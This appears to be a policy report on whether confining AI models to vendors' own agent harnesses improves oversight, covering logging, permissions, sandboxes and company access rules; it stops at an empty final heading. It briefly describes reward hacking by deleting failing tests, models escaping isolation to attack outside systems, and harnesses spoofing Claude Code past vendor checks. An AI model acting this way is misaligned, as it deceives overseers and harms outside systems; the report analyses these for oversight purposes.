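# Does restricting AI models to their vendors' own agent harnesses improve oversight?

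## What an agent harness is and what oversight requires of it

An agent harness, which some programmers call a scaffold, is the software around an artificial intelligence (AI) model that lets it carry out tasks. A model working inside a harness is an agent. A large language model takes in text and returns text, so it can write a command that deletes a folder, but the harness has to run the command. The harness also gives the model a set of tools, chooses what goes into its next input, checks whether an action needs a person's approval, and keeps a record of the work.

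Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are first-party harnesses, meaning that the company that makes the harness also makes the model. OpenCode, an open-source program that works with models from many companies, is a third-party harness. Users have reason to care which harness they get, because the same model can perform differently in each. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a programming test on which the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in OpenCode and 12% in the agent built into Cursor, a commercial code editor. The test had only 50 tasks, so that is about one success versus six, and the exact ratio deserves little weight. But the paper cites several other such gaps, some of them larger.

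Some companies allow certain models, or certain subscriptions, to run only in their own harness, a practice this report calls confinement. The safety argument for confinement is that a company that controls the harness may be able to see and stop more of what its models do. The worry is that users who dislike the restriction will switch to alternatives that nobody monitors. Both claims depend on which computer does what.

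### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer opens Codex on a laptop and types "fix the failing tests". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written from inside OpenAI, describes what happens next.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, the name of the current folder, and finally the developer's sentence. It sends the prompt to OpenAI's servers through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a company's model, usually for a charge per use. The server adds its own system message and runs the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In this case, it returns a request to run the project's tests.

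Before anything happens on the laptop, the harness determines whether the command may run. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists several settings for this step in the company's own product. In Manual mode, the harness prompts the user for approval before every file edit and shell command. In Auto mode, now usually the default for interactive sessions, a classifier (an automated system that labels actions as risky or harmless) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

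If the command passes, it runs on the laptop, among the developer's own files, though a sandbox may limit what it can reach. Gertler and colleagues treat the sandbox and permissions as separate because each can fail while the other works. An agent can destroy a week's work inside a working sandbox if nobody required it to ask first, and approval rules can't contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. A sandbox also may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, so any tool the developer adds from elsewhere needs its own guardrails.

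The harness then adds the command's output, such as three failed tests and an error message, to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the server. The model outputs a request for a source file, and the harness reads the file and sends it. The model then outputs an edit, and the harness applies it and runs the tests again. Bolin notes that a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops when the model returns a message to the user without another tool request. All the requests and actions for one task make up a session.

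De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires a harness to have a loop, tools, management of the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The last requirement matters most for oversight. A check that blocks file deletion meets it, but a line in the prompt asking the model not to delete files does not.

In this arrangement the model runs on the vendor's servers and the commands run on the user's machine. The model needs the results of those commands to continue, so the harness sends them to the server. As of January 2026, Codex sent the conversation history again with every request, condensing it only when it grew too long. The vendor therefore gets each command the model proposes and each result the harness reports, but not what else happens on the machine. If a script on the user's machine sends forty emails and prints "done",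 the server receives "done", along with the script if the model wrote or read it. A third-party harness calling the same API has to send much the same material, so a vendor may gain less additional information from its own harness than it first appears.

The user usually has the fullest record of what an agent did. Claude Code writes each message and tool use to a plain text file on the user's own disk, where the user can read or delete it. This changes when the vendor runs the harness as well as the model. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a version of Claude Code that runs in virtual machines managed by Anthropic, with all outgoing network traffic passing through a proxy that logs it.

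### Channels to a model

A channel is any route by which a user reaches a model. The main ones differ in who is in a position to watch.

| Channel | Where the model runs | Where the commands run | Who can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party harness on the user's machine | Vendor's servers | User's machine | Vendor: prompts and outputs. User: the whole session and its effects |
| First-party harness in the vendor's cloud | Vendor's servers | Vendor's virtual machines | Vendor: prompts, outputs and outgoing traffic. User: the session |
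| API with a third-party harness | Vendor's servers | Wherever the user runs the harness | Vendor: prompts and outputs. Harness maker: whatever its software reports |
| Cloud provider | Usually the provider's servers | Wherever the user runs the harness | Provider: prompts and outputs. Vendor: under some arrangements only |
| Reseller | Servers the user may know nothing about | Wherever the user runs the harness | Reseller, and whoever runs the model behind it |
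| Local copy of an open-weight model | User's own or rented hardware | The same, or nearby | User. An owner of rented hardware sees something |

A vendor may be able to observe how its models are used without actually doing so. For example, some business customers have agreements under which the vendor keeps nothing after answering a request.

The cloud row is the least intuitive because a customer could use the same model through the same cloud company and have a different watcher, depending on the product. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Anthropic's models through a service called Bedrock. For the Claude Fable models on Bedrock, AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them, and that Anthropic does not receive them. With another product, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic holds the retained data, according to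 its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

A vendor that controls the harness usually sees the traffic too, but not always. Developers can use Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, through Amazon Bedrock, in which case the conversation stays with Amazon. Users can also point OpenAI's harness, Codex, at any server that accepts the same kind of request, including one unconnected to OpenAI.

Resellers add to the chain of companies that handle a user's request. In August 2026 a coding model called Ox Alpha appeared for free in OpenCode and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Someone could presumably read the code that users sent it, but SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reported that no company had admitted to making the model and that users could not tell where their code was going.

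Open-weight models are at the far end, because anyone can download the parameters and run them without the maker's involvement, and the maker sees nothing of how they are used. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggest that companies renting out computing hardware could help oversee large deployments of these models. That would not cover an individual with a good enough computer at home.

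### Seeing, judging and stopping

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce risk. They add that intervening requires both the understanding to recognize when to act and the control to do so. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) similarly describes oversight as the capacity to "monitor, interpret, and intervene". Overseeing an agent therefore requires the ability to see what it does, judge it, and stop or correct it, and software can help with each of these.

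An overseer can easily have the first ability and lack the others. If the agent deletes the developer's failing tests, the remaining tests pass, and someone who looks only at the result sees a success. This is reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gives it as the reason users must review an agent's working as well as its output. Judgment also needs context that no log contains. A command to empty a customer database looks the same on the vendor's server whether the database is real or a practice copy, but the developer knows which it is.

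Stopping an agent effectively depends mostly on timing. A Claude Code user can press Escape to cancel a running command, and can undo file edits because the harness copies each file before changing it. Neither can recall a sent message, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the undo does not cover remote databases or deployed software. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that emergency switches and rollbacks may be useless against irreversible actions, and that agents can work faster than people can follow. For such actions, a permission check before execution is more useful than any record made afterwards.

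Public accounts of agents describe records of what an agent did much more often than ways to stop it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces. Only 6 made clear at what point a person or rule could interrupt the agent, 4 showed whether the checker was independent of the agent, and 2 described recovery. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents by hand for their detail, and a company may have controls that it never describes, so the counts don't measure how often these controls are missing. They do suggest that a claim of better logging should not be treated as a claim of better oversight.

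### Who oversees, and what

At least five parties might oversee an agent, and each has different information and powers. The user knows the task's purpose and can interrupt it, but Shi and DiFranzo note that constant approval requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent. An employer can set permission rules for a whole organization and inspect its own machines. The vendor sees requests from many customers and can refuse them or retrain the model, but it knows little about any one customer's purposes. An outside evaluator sees only what others agree to show. A regulator tends to work from records, and needs to know where agents are in use and by whom before it can request the right ones.

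Restricting a model to its vendor's harness puts the vendor in a better position to oversee it, but helps the other four parties only if the vendor shares some of what it gains. An employer that had built its monitoring into a third-party harness could end up worse off.

Oversight also depends on whether the overseer is looking for misuse by a person or unwanted behavior by the model. Chan and colleagues separate malicious use, where a person sets an agent to do harm, from malfunction, where the agent goes wrong because of a design flaw or because an attacker has tampered with its inputs. The user is working against the overseer in cases of misuse, but is on the overseer's side when the model behaves in unwanted ways.

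A determined user who intends misuse can alter a harness that runs on their own laptop or feed it false information. Controls on the vendor's servers are much harder to get around. For example, Anthropic's *Zero data retention* states that when an organization's no-retention agreement makes it ineligible for the Fable models, the server rejects its requests "regardless of client configuration". Some misuse shows up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. To address this, Anthropic made 30 days' data retention the general rule for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, with exceptions for some eligible organizations. That rule covers the API as well as Claude Code, so it doesn't depend on confinement. Confinement helps against misuse only to the extent that it gives the server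 better information or keeps the user on a monitored channel.

When the risk is unwanted behavior by the model, the user normally wants to prevent it too, since nobody wants their own agent to wipe their disk. Permission checks and sandboxes on the user's laptop can then be effective, because the user has every reason to leave them on. There is some evidence that the harness makes a large difference here. Gertler and colleagues relay a finding from OpenAI, whose models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised outside systems. In a later evaluation, the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt. However, the comparison was with a research setup, and the original tests had lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's products. The finding supports using a good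 harness, but it would take a comparison with a careful third-party harness to show whether the model's own maker has to supply it.

### Three strengths of confinement

In the mildest form of restriction, the vendor releases a model in its own products first and opens the API to other harnesses later. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, subscribers got it first in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-5.5* that the API would come later because API deployments "require different safeguards", and promised access very soon.

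A stronger form of restriction ties the subscription to the vendor's harness. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* terms reserve subscription sign-in for Claude Code and Anthropic's other applications, and require developers building their own products to use API keys or a cloud provider. Third-party harnesses can still use the model at API prices. The restriction applies only to how people pay, but price may still influence which harness many of them choose.

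In the strongest form of restriction, customers can use a model only through its maker's harness. Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that two new coding models, SWE-1.5 from Windsurf and Composer-1 from Cursor, were available only through their makers' editors, with no separate API yet. VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* similarly described Composer-1's successor as a model for Cursor's users. This is the only form of restriction in which every customer's use of a model passes through its maker's harness. A customer who objects cannot wait for the API or pay a higher price, and has to choose a different model.

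## How far AI companies have tied models to their own harnesses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted the use of their models in other companies' harnesses, in different ways. OpenAI released several models in its own products between one day and just under four weeks before adding them to the API. Anthropic and Google limited which harnesses subscribers could use, but kept selling their models through metered APIs to people who preferred another harness.

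### OpenAI: Codex first, the API later

OpenAI rates the harm its models could enable under its Preparedness Framework policy. A model rated High for cybersecurity could remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities automatically. A model rated Critical could, without human guidance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them.

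The first of the delayed models, GPT‑5.2‑Codex, was below both levels. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), dated December 18, announced its release to paying ChatGPT users in every version of Codex. The company wrote that it was working towards "safely enabling" API access in the coming weeks, and that it was already planning as though each new model might be High. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the model reached the API on January 14, 27 days later.

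It is hard to tell what changed in those 27 days, which included Christmas and New Year. The changelog entry describes the model but lists no new safeguards. The model apparently stayed the same, since Neowin's *OpenAI's most advanced coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, is now available via API* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling it "the same model available in Codex".

The delay may also have kept less capability from attackers than it seemed to. GPT-5.2, the general model on which GPT-5.2-Codex was based, had been in the API since December 11, so an attacker who couldn't get GPT-5.2-Codex there could still use a closely related model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) later reported nearly identical scores for the two on a set of cybersecurity challenges, 67.7% for GPT-5.2 and 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. This is only one test, though, and OpenAI had described GPT-5.2-Codex as its strongest model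 yet for cybersecurity.

The safety explanation is more convincing for GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5. It scored 77.6% on the same challenges and was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule it out. Paying users got the model in Codex immediately, and OpenAI promised to add API access once it could do so safely. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, connected the delay to scale, since full API access would let people automate their use of the model.

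The API also made it harder for OpenAI to know who was using the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes protections built around individual accounts. Users had to log in to get the model's strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI recorded strikes against each account, and people who frequently made high-risk requests had to verify their identity. This works well enough when an account belongs to one person, but an API customer may be a company with thousands of users, whose requests all reach OpenAI under the company's name. If one of those users is preparing an attack, OpenAI may have to choose between cutting off the whole company and letting the attacker continue.

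OpenAI's answer was the safety identifier, a code that an API customer can attach to a request to show which of its users made it. OpenAI promised in the system card that this would be available for the API launch. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may suspend a single suspicious user, after human review and warnings, if the customer supplies identifiers, but the customer's entire organization may lose access if it doesn't. This gives customers a good reason to cooperate, but OpenAI still depends on them to know who their users are.

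For its first four days, GPT-5.3-Codex was available only in OpenAI's own products. On February 9, GitHub (2026) began gradually rolling it out in its coding assistant, Copilot, including GitHub's own command-line tool and coding agent. The model reached the API on February 24, 19 days after release. OpenAI may have been comfortable with the Copilot rollout because Copilot users also sign in to individual accounts, though that is a guess. If it is right, OpenAI cared more about knowing who was using the model than about which harness they used.

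By April the delay had shrunk to one day. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which it also rated High, in ChatGPT and Codex on April 23 and in the API on April 24. It had been working on the API's separate safeguards with partners and customers, and must have done most of that work before the launch. GPT-5.5 was running in some outside harnesses even earlier. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the release, and its announcement quotes the head of a drug-discovery company on using GPT-5.5 "in our harness".

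When OpenAI opened API access to GPT-5.5, it updated the model's system card to describe additional safeguards. The card doesn't mark which passages were new, but one passage covers API customers that handle a lot of cybersecurity work or sell coding tools, which would include many makers of third-party harnesses. For some of these customers, OpenAI preserves the content that its classifiers flag as a severe cybersecurity risk, so that its own staff can investigate. With others, OpenAI and the customer share information about threats. OpenAI sees misuse less directly under the second arrangement, because it relies on what the customer passes on.

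| Model | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | First public release | API release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | December 18, 2025, in Codex | January 14, 2026 | 27 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | February 5, 2026, in Codex | February 24, 2026 | 19 days |
| GPT-5.5 | High | April 23, 2026, in ChatGPT and Codex | April 24, 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | September 3, 2026, to selected organizations | Planned for the following days, alongside ChatGPT | None planned between ChatGPT and the API |

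### GPT-6 Astra and the API

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, a level no earlier model had reached. If OpenAI confined models according to their danger, Astra should have been the most confined of the four. In expert-led tests, it had found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections.

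Yet OpenAI did not give Codex priority over the API when it released GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model went first to a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak Access program, and that paying ChatGPT users and API developers would get it together in the following days. OpenAI also planned to offer Astra through Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock. One customer quoted by OpenAI was putting Astra into the harness of Devin, a third-party coding agent, on launch day.

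OpenAI restricted what people could do with Astra and who could do it. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders planned for later. The company even offers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model that it also rates Critical, through the API. Customers need approval, and must set up a project and list the internet addresses they will send requests from. In the general defensive program, each approval covers only a particular person or service using a particular model in a particular product.

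Some of Astra's monitoring also works whichever harness the customer uses. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers for misaligned behavior, such as unauthorized actions. If the monitor pauses a task in one of OpenAI's own products, ChatGPT or Codex, the company may ask the user to review the action before the task continues, but in the API the task stops. An API customer is therefore more likely to lose legitimate work to a false alarm, though a dangerous action should stop in either case.

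The simplest explanation for this history is that OpenAI held models back until its API safeguards were ready. Most of the record fits this explanation. GPT-5.4, another model that OpenAI rated High, reached the API on March 5, nine days after GPT-5.3-Codex. Astra was also harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

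GPT-5.2-Codex fits less well, because it had the lowest rating but the longest delay. OpenAI may have needed more time because it was doing this for the first time. It may also have wanted to give developers a reason to subscribe to Codex, though the only reason it gave was safety. OpenAI treated confinement as a temporary measure and did not conclude that a more dangerous model had to stay in Codex.

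### Anthropic's changing subscription rules

Anthropic's Pro and Max plans charge a flat monthly fee, while its API charges by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Claude Code works with either. For a time OpenCode did too, because it could identify itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code and so use a subscription.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked this. VentureBeat reported that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, announced that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". Shihipar gave technical instability as the main reason, saying that unauthorized harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not properly diagnose. When such a harness hit an error, users often blamed the model. The new safeguards also automatically banned some users whose activity had set off abuse filters, and Anthropic had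 to start reversing those bans.

Many developers suspected that the real issue was cost. The top Max plan cost $200 a month, and one user of the forum Hacker News estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. Claude Code limited how quickly subscribers could use the model. These developers said outside harnesses didn't have those limits, so an agent could write and test code all night.

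In a separate decision at about the same time, staff at xAI, a rival AI company, lost access to Claude, which they had been using through the code editor Cursor. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing products, and the company had withdrawn OpenAI's access on similar grounds in August 2025. Such bans apply whatever harness the competitor uses, so neither case is an example of confinement.

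Anthropic kept changing its rules for subscribers after the January block. It cut off third-party harnesses from its subscriptions in April, announced a plan based on credits in May, and reversed course in June. On October 7 it reportedly opened its subscriptions to outside tools.

Anthropic's written terms, as of November, still forbid developers to offer a Claude login inside their own applications, send requests through their users' Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plans, or collect or store users' Claude login credentials. On a plain reading, a company could not sell a new harness that runs on its customers' Claude subscriptions.

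The same terms do let a company run Claude Code inside its own product if it leaves the program unmodified and each user signs in and pays Anthropic directly, or pays a supported cloud provider. The company may not remove any of the sign-in methods or resell the usage. Individuals seem to have more freedom than companies, because the advertised plan limits are based on ordinary personal use of both Claude Code and the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Someone who writes a small tool for their own use may therefore be within the rules when a company selling the same tool would not be. The October opening would be consistent with the terms if it covered only uses like these. If it went further, Anthropic had not updated the terms to reflect that a month later.

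### Google and the unmodified harness

Google made a similar change with its own harness, Antigravity. In February 2026 it suspended users who had connected third-party harnesses to their Antigravity subscriptions. Its December 1 terms allow other tools to call Antigravity as long as they don't modify it.

Suppose a developer writes a program that hands out coding tasks overnight. The program could start Antigravity, give it a task and collect the result. Google's harness would still assemble the prompts, run the commands and apply its permission checks, so Google would lose little of the visibility and control its harness provides. The program could instead use the developer's login credentials to contact Google's servers directly. The developer's program would then be the harness, and Google could see only what passed through its servers.

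Anthropic and Google have thus ended up with similar compromises. Another company can put its own interface or scheduler on top of the vendor's harness, but can't replace the harness and keep the subscription price. This is less restrictive than requiring everyone to use the vendor's own interface, but it does little for a developer who dislikes how the harness manages context or chooses tools, since those parts must stay unmodified.

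### How the companies enforce the restrictions

The simplest and most effective method is to withhold a new model from the public API, as OpenAI did during its delays. Customers then couldn't get the model through the API by changing a setting on their own computers. But this method doesn't guarantee that everyone with access uses the vendor's harness. In January, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced that OpenCode would work with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their subscriptions in OpenCode. If this was working by February 5, some subscribers could have used GPT-5.3-Codex in a third-party harness on the day it came out.

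To restrict subscriptions, a company has to tell subscribers from customers who pay by usage, and it can start with their credentials. An Anthropic subscriber signs in through OAuth, a standard way to authorize a program without giving it a password, and the program receives a token linked to the subscription. A developer paying by usage has an API key. The company can easily tell the two apart and apply different prices and limits to each.

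A subscription token identifies the paying customer but not the program sending the request, so the company also looks for signs that the request comes from its official harness. These signs can never be conclusive, because the harness runs on the user's computer and another program can imitate what it sends. Stricter checks stop more imitators but risk blocking genuine customers with unusual habits, as the mistaken bans in January suggest.

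Contracts cover some of what technical checks miss. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its login rules without warning, and Google has suspended subscribers for breaking similar rules. Contracts probably work best against companies, which have something to lose and whose public products are much easier to notice than a person's private script.

All these methods work better for managing ordinary customers than for stopping determined attackers, who can imitate the official harness or open another account and are unlikely to worry about breaching a contract.

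### Do the reasons fit the restrictions?

Anthropic blocked the use of OpenCode with a subscription but allowed it with an API key. A good explanation for the block should also explain why using it with an API key was acceptable.

Missing telemetry alone cannot explain why Anthropic treats subscribers who use third-party harnesses differently from customers who pay API prices. Telemetry is the automatic reporting that a program sends its maker about errors and use, and a third-party harness does not supply Claude Code's telemetry however the customer pays. Support problems also arise with both groups, because an API customer can blame Claude for a bug in OpenCode as easily as a subscriber can. Both problems are real, and Anthropic may reasonably accept them only from customers who pay full price, but then the argument rests largely on price.

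Abuse filters are a somewhat better reason for the restriction. Anthropic presumably expects subscription traffic to look like one person using Claude Code, so traffic from a harness that falsely identifies itself as Claude Code and behaves differently could look like a stolen or shared account. Some of this confusion came from the false identification. A vendor could let outside harnesses identify themselves openly and set its filters accordingly. OpenAI's safety identifiers show that a company can get useful information from outside software without requiring customers to use the company's own harness.

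Anthropic's restriction closely matches a concern about cost, since the company allowed the same harness once the customer paid by the token. A flat-rate plan depends on most people using less than their limit, and a program that works all night will use far more of that limit than a person who takes breaks. However, the $1,000 estimate came from one user and described Claude Code itself, so a subscriber can apparently use more than they pay for without leaving Anthropic's harness. Usage figures for subscribers in each harness would show whether OpenCode's users cost Anthropic much more, but VentureBeat's account has none.

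The reasons VentureBeat reported from Anthropic did not include preventing dangerous misuse, and the block would have done little to prevent it. Someone who wanted Claude's help with an attack could buy an API key and continue in OpenCode. OpenAI did give safety as its reason, and its restriction could at least serve that purpose because it kept the new model out of the public API altogether. The safety case is strongest for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the model was more capable than anything OpenAI then sold through its API and OpenAI still needed a way to identify the people behind each customer's requests.

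### What stayed open

Anthropic's API stayed open to third-party harnesses, so OpenCode could adapt almost immediately after the January block. Its makers launched a $200-a-month plan that reportedly sent requests through an enterprise API connection instead of users' Claude subscriptions. Developers could also keep using Google's Gemini models through a metered API while Google enforced the Antigravity rules.

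OpenAI delayed API access to new models three times, for only 47 days in total, and older models remained available. For 15 of those days, GitHub was already rolling out GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot. During the rest of the period from December 2025 to December 2026, developers could generally avoid these companies' own harnesses by paying per token. If the Hacker News estimate is right, this could cost a heavy Claude user at least five times as much.

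## What a company can log through its own harness and through its API

A company that runs its own harness mainly gains a better record of which requests belong together, since it receives the text of the requests through the API too. Anthropic has studied agents through both its API and Claude Code, and its results give the best available idea of how much the harness adds.

### Anthropic's two views of its own traffic

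Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. The researchers examined each call separately because they had no reliable way to group API requests into sessions.

In Claude Code, researchers could follow a session from start to finish, so they could measure how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They could also measure how often users approved actions in advance or interrupted the agent. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. The sample of API calls provides no comparable count of people.

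The API sample was much broader, covering thousands of customers and many kinds of work. The researchers had Claude grade each call for risk and autonomy. They found that 80% of calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of calls, about 8,000 in the sample, looked irreversible. These figures depend heavily on Claude's judgment. When the researchers checked its work by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the customer data directly.

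Anthropic could not establish some facts at all. One group of calls involved agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were executed. It suspected that many apparent data thefts were security tests, but could not confirm this. An agent that seemed to work alone might also have had a person checking its output later, in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic couldn't see.

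First-party harnesses would fix only some of these problems, most clearly that of grouping requests into sessions. If Claude Code runs a trading script on a user's laptop and the script prints "order filled", the record may not show whether the trade was real, because a practice exchange can return the same message. Later human review is also hard to see from inside a harness. For example, a programmer's colleague may check the code the day after the Claude Code session ends.

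### One task, sixty calls

Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace an outdated payment library in an online shop. The main agent calls the model 24 times. It also starts three subagents, which are helper agents with separate conversations. One finds every place where the shop uses the old library, another studies the new library's documentation, and the last rewrites the tests. Each subagent calls the model 12 times, for a total of 60 calls.

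If the developer uses a third-party harness that attaches no labels, the vendor receives 60 unlabeled requests. Each one usually includes the earlier turns of its own conversation. The main agent's 24th request, for example, contains the developer's instruction, the model's tool calls so far and their results. Someone who found the last request from each of the four conversations could read almost everything that had passed between the harness and the model. Even in the API study, where the researchers analyzed each call separately, Claude could use the conversation history up to that point.

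Those four requests are hard to find because they may arrive among thousands of others from the same customer, many with the same standing instructions. A vendor that had stored the text could look for requests that begin the same way, and could probably match the main agent's instructions to the opening of each subagent's conversation. This would often work, but it would fail when a harness condensed a long conversation into a summary or when a company ran hundreds of nearly identical tasks at once. Anthropic said it had no *reliable* way to group requests, so it may have had unreliable ones.

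The request text also leaves out most of what happened between calls. Suppose the model asks to install the new library and the next request includes output showing that the installation succeeded. The vendor can't tell whether the developer approved the command, a saved rule allowed it, or the harness didn't require approval. The record also won't show any files that the installer changed without printing anything about them.

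Claude Code solves the grouping problem by labeling its requests. It uses the same Messages endpoint as other API customers, but Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* lists extra headers, which are short fields outside a request's main text. All 60 requests would carry the same session ID, and the 36 from subagents would also carry an ID for the particular subagent. If a subagent started a helper of its own, another header would identify the parent. Anthropic could sort the task's requests into its four conversations without reading any of them.

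When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, recent versions also send extra headers by default. These include the kind of subagent, whether the harness has just condensed the conversation, how long each tool ran, and a random ID linking the requests that serve one user prompt. Anthropic says these headers never contain prompt text or file contents. They also don't record who approved an action, and the running times exclude time spent waiting for permission.

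These labels are useful, but developers other than the model's maker can supply them too. OpenCode already sends its own session labels, according to a feature request on Cursor's forum, *Grouping requests into conversations using an API gateway*.

### The fullest record goes to the employer

Claude Code can produce a much more detailed log than the one in its request headers. It does this through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending records of software activity to a system the customer chooses. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, this log can show whether someone accepted or rejected an action, how long the decision took and whether the tool then ran successfully. It also distinguishes the user's choices from those made by a setting or by a hook, a program the customer has added to check actions. In the payment example, the log would put each subagent's work under the main agent's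 call that started it.

This log goes to a collector that the employer chooses. It is off by default, and when turned on it omits prompt text, command details and file contents unless the customer asks for them. An administrator can prevent developers from sending the records elsewhere, but must lock a separate setting to prevent them from turning the export off.

The log has gaps even with every logging option turned on. Anthropic says that when an automatic setting allows a command, the log doesn't show which of several possible settings was responsible. Programs that the agent starts don't inherit the address of the employer's collector, so they send it nothing unless someone configures them separately. If the agent ran an installer, the employer would learn that it ran and succeeded, but perhaps not everything it did.

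Anthropic must also receive some information about approvals, since its February study measured how often users let Claude Code work without asking for approval. Claude Code sends Anthropic automatic reports, which the company's public documentation describes only in general terms, as measures of speed, reliability and usage patterns. Anthropic states that they include no code or file paths.

Since August 2026, both parties have also had a record they can use. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that Enterprise customers could retrieve a transcript of each Claude Code session, including prompts, responses and tool activity, from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions run on users' machines for six years by default, according to its *API and data retention*, though an employer can set a different period. A company that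 buys only API access can get a feed of account activity, such as logins and changes to settings, but no session transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*.

| Record | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and responses | Prompts, tool requests, tool results and replies | Anthropic, or the cloud provider running the model |
| Session and subagent IDs | Which session and subagent sent a request | Whoever receives the request |
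| Claude Code's automatic reports | Speed, reliability and usage patterns | Anthropic, unless the user turns them off |
| OpenTelemetry log | Tool results, approvals, rejections and changes of permission mode | The employer's own collector, if the employer sets one up |
| Enterprise session transcript | Prompts, responses and tool activity for a whole session | Anthropic stores it and the employer can retrieve it |
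| Transcript on the user's disk | Messages and tool uses | The user. Claude Code deletes it after 30 days by default |

An employer that wants to know who approved a deployment will therefore learn more from its own OpenTelemetry log than from the other records in the table. The employer needs a harness that produces such a log, but the harness doesn't have to come from the model's maker.

### When the server keeps the conversation

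The difference between what a vendor can log through its API and through its own harness also depends on how a customer uses the API. In the payment example, the harness kept each conversation and resent it with every request. Some newer API features let the customer store the conversation on the vendor's servers instead.

Anthropic's version for ordinary API requests is the message thread. The server holds the conversation, the standing instructions and the list of tools, so the harness doesn't have to resend them. If the main agent and the three subagents each had a thread, Anthropic could sort the 60 requests into four conversations without comparing any text, but it would still need a way to connect the four. Anthropic keeps the thread only in memory and deletes it within an hour of its last use, so it would help live monitoring more than an investigation a week later.

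Claude Managed Agents narrows the gap further. Anthropic runs the agent's session and keeps the transcript on its servers until the customer deletes it. Customers can also host these agents and store the transcripts themselves. A customer using the hosted version through the API could leave Anthropic with a more lasting record than a business using Claude Code on laptops under a no-retention agreement. But Anthropic gets that record by performing many of a harness's functions, so the example doesn't show that it could see as much through someone else's harness.

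How much a vendor can log also depends on where the tools run. When a model uses Anthropic's code execution tool, the code runs in a container, an isolated environment that Anthropic hosts, and Anthropic may keep the container's data for up to 30 days. Anthropic can therefore inspect more than it could if the code ran on the customer's own machine. A vendor that wants to see more of an agent's effects can offer to run the agent's tools, even if it doesn't control the rest of the harness.

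### Zero data retention

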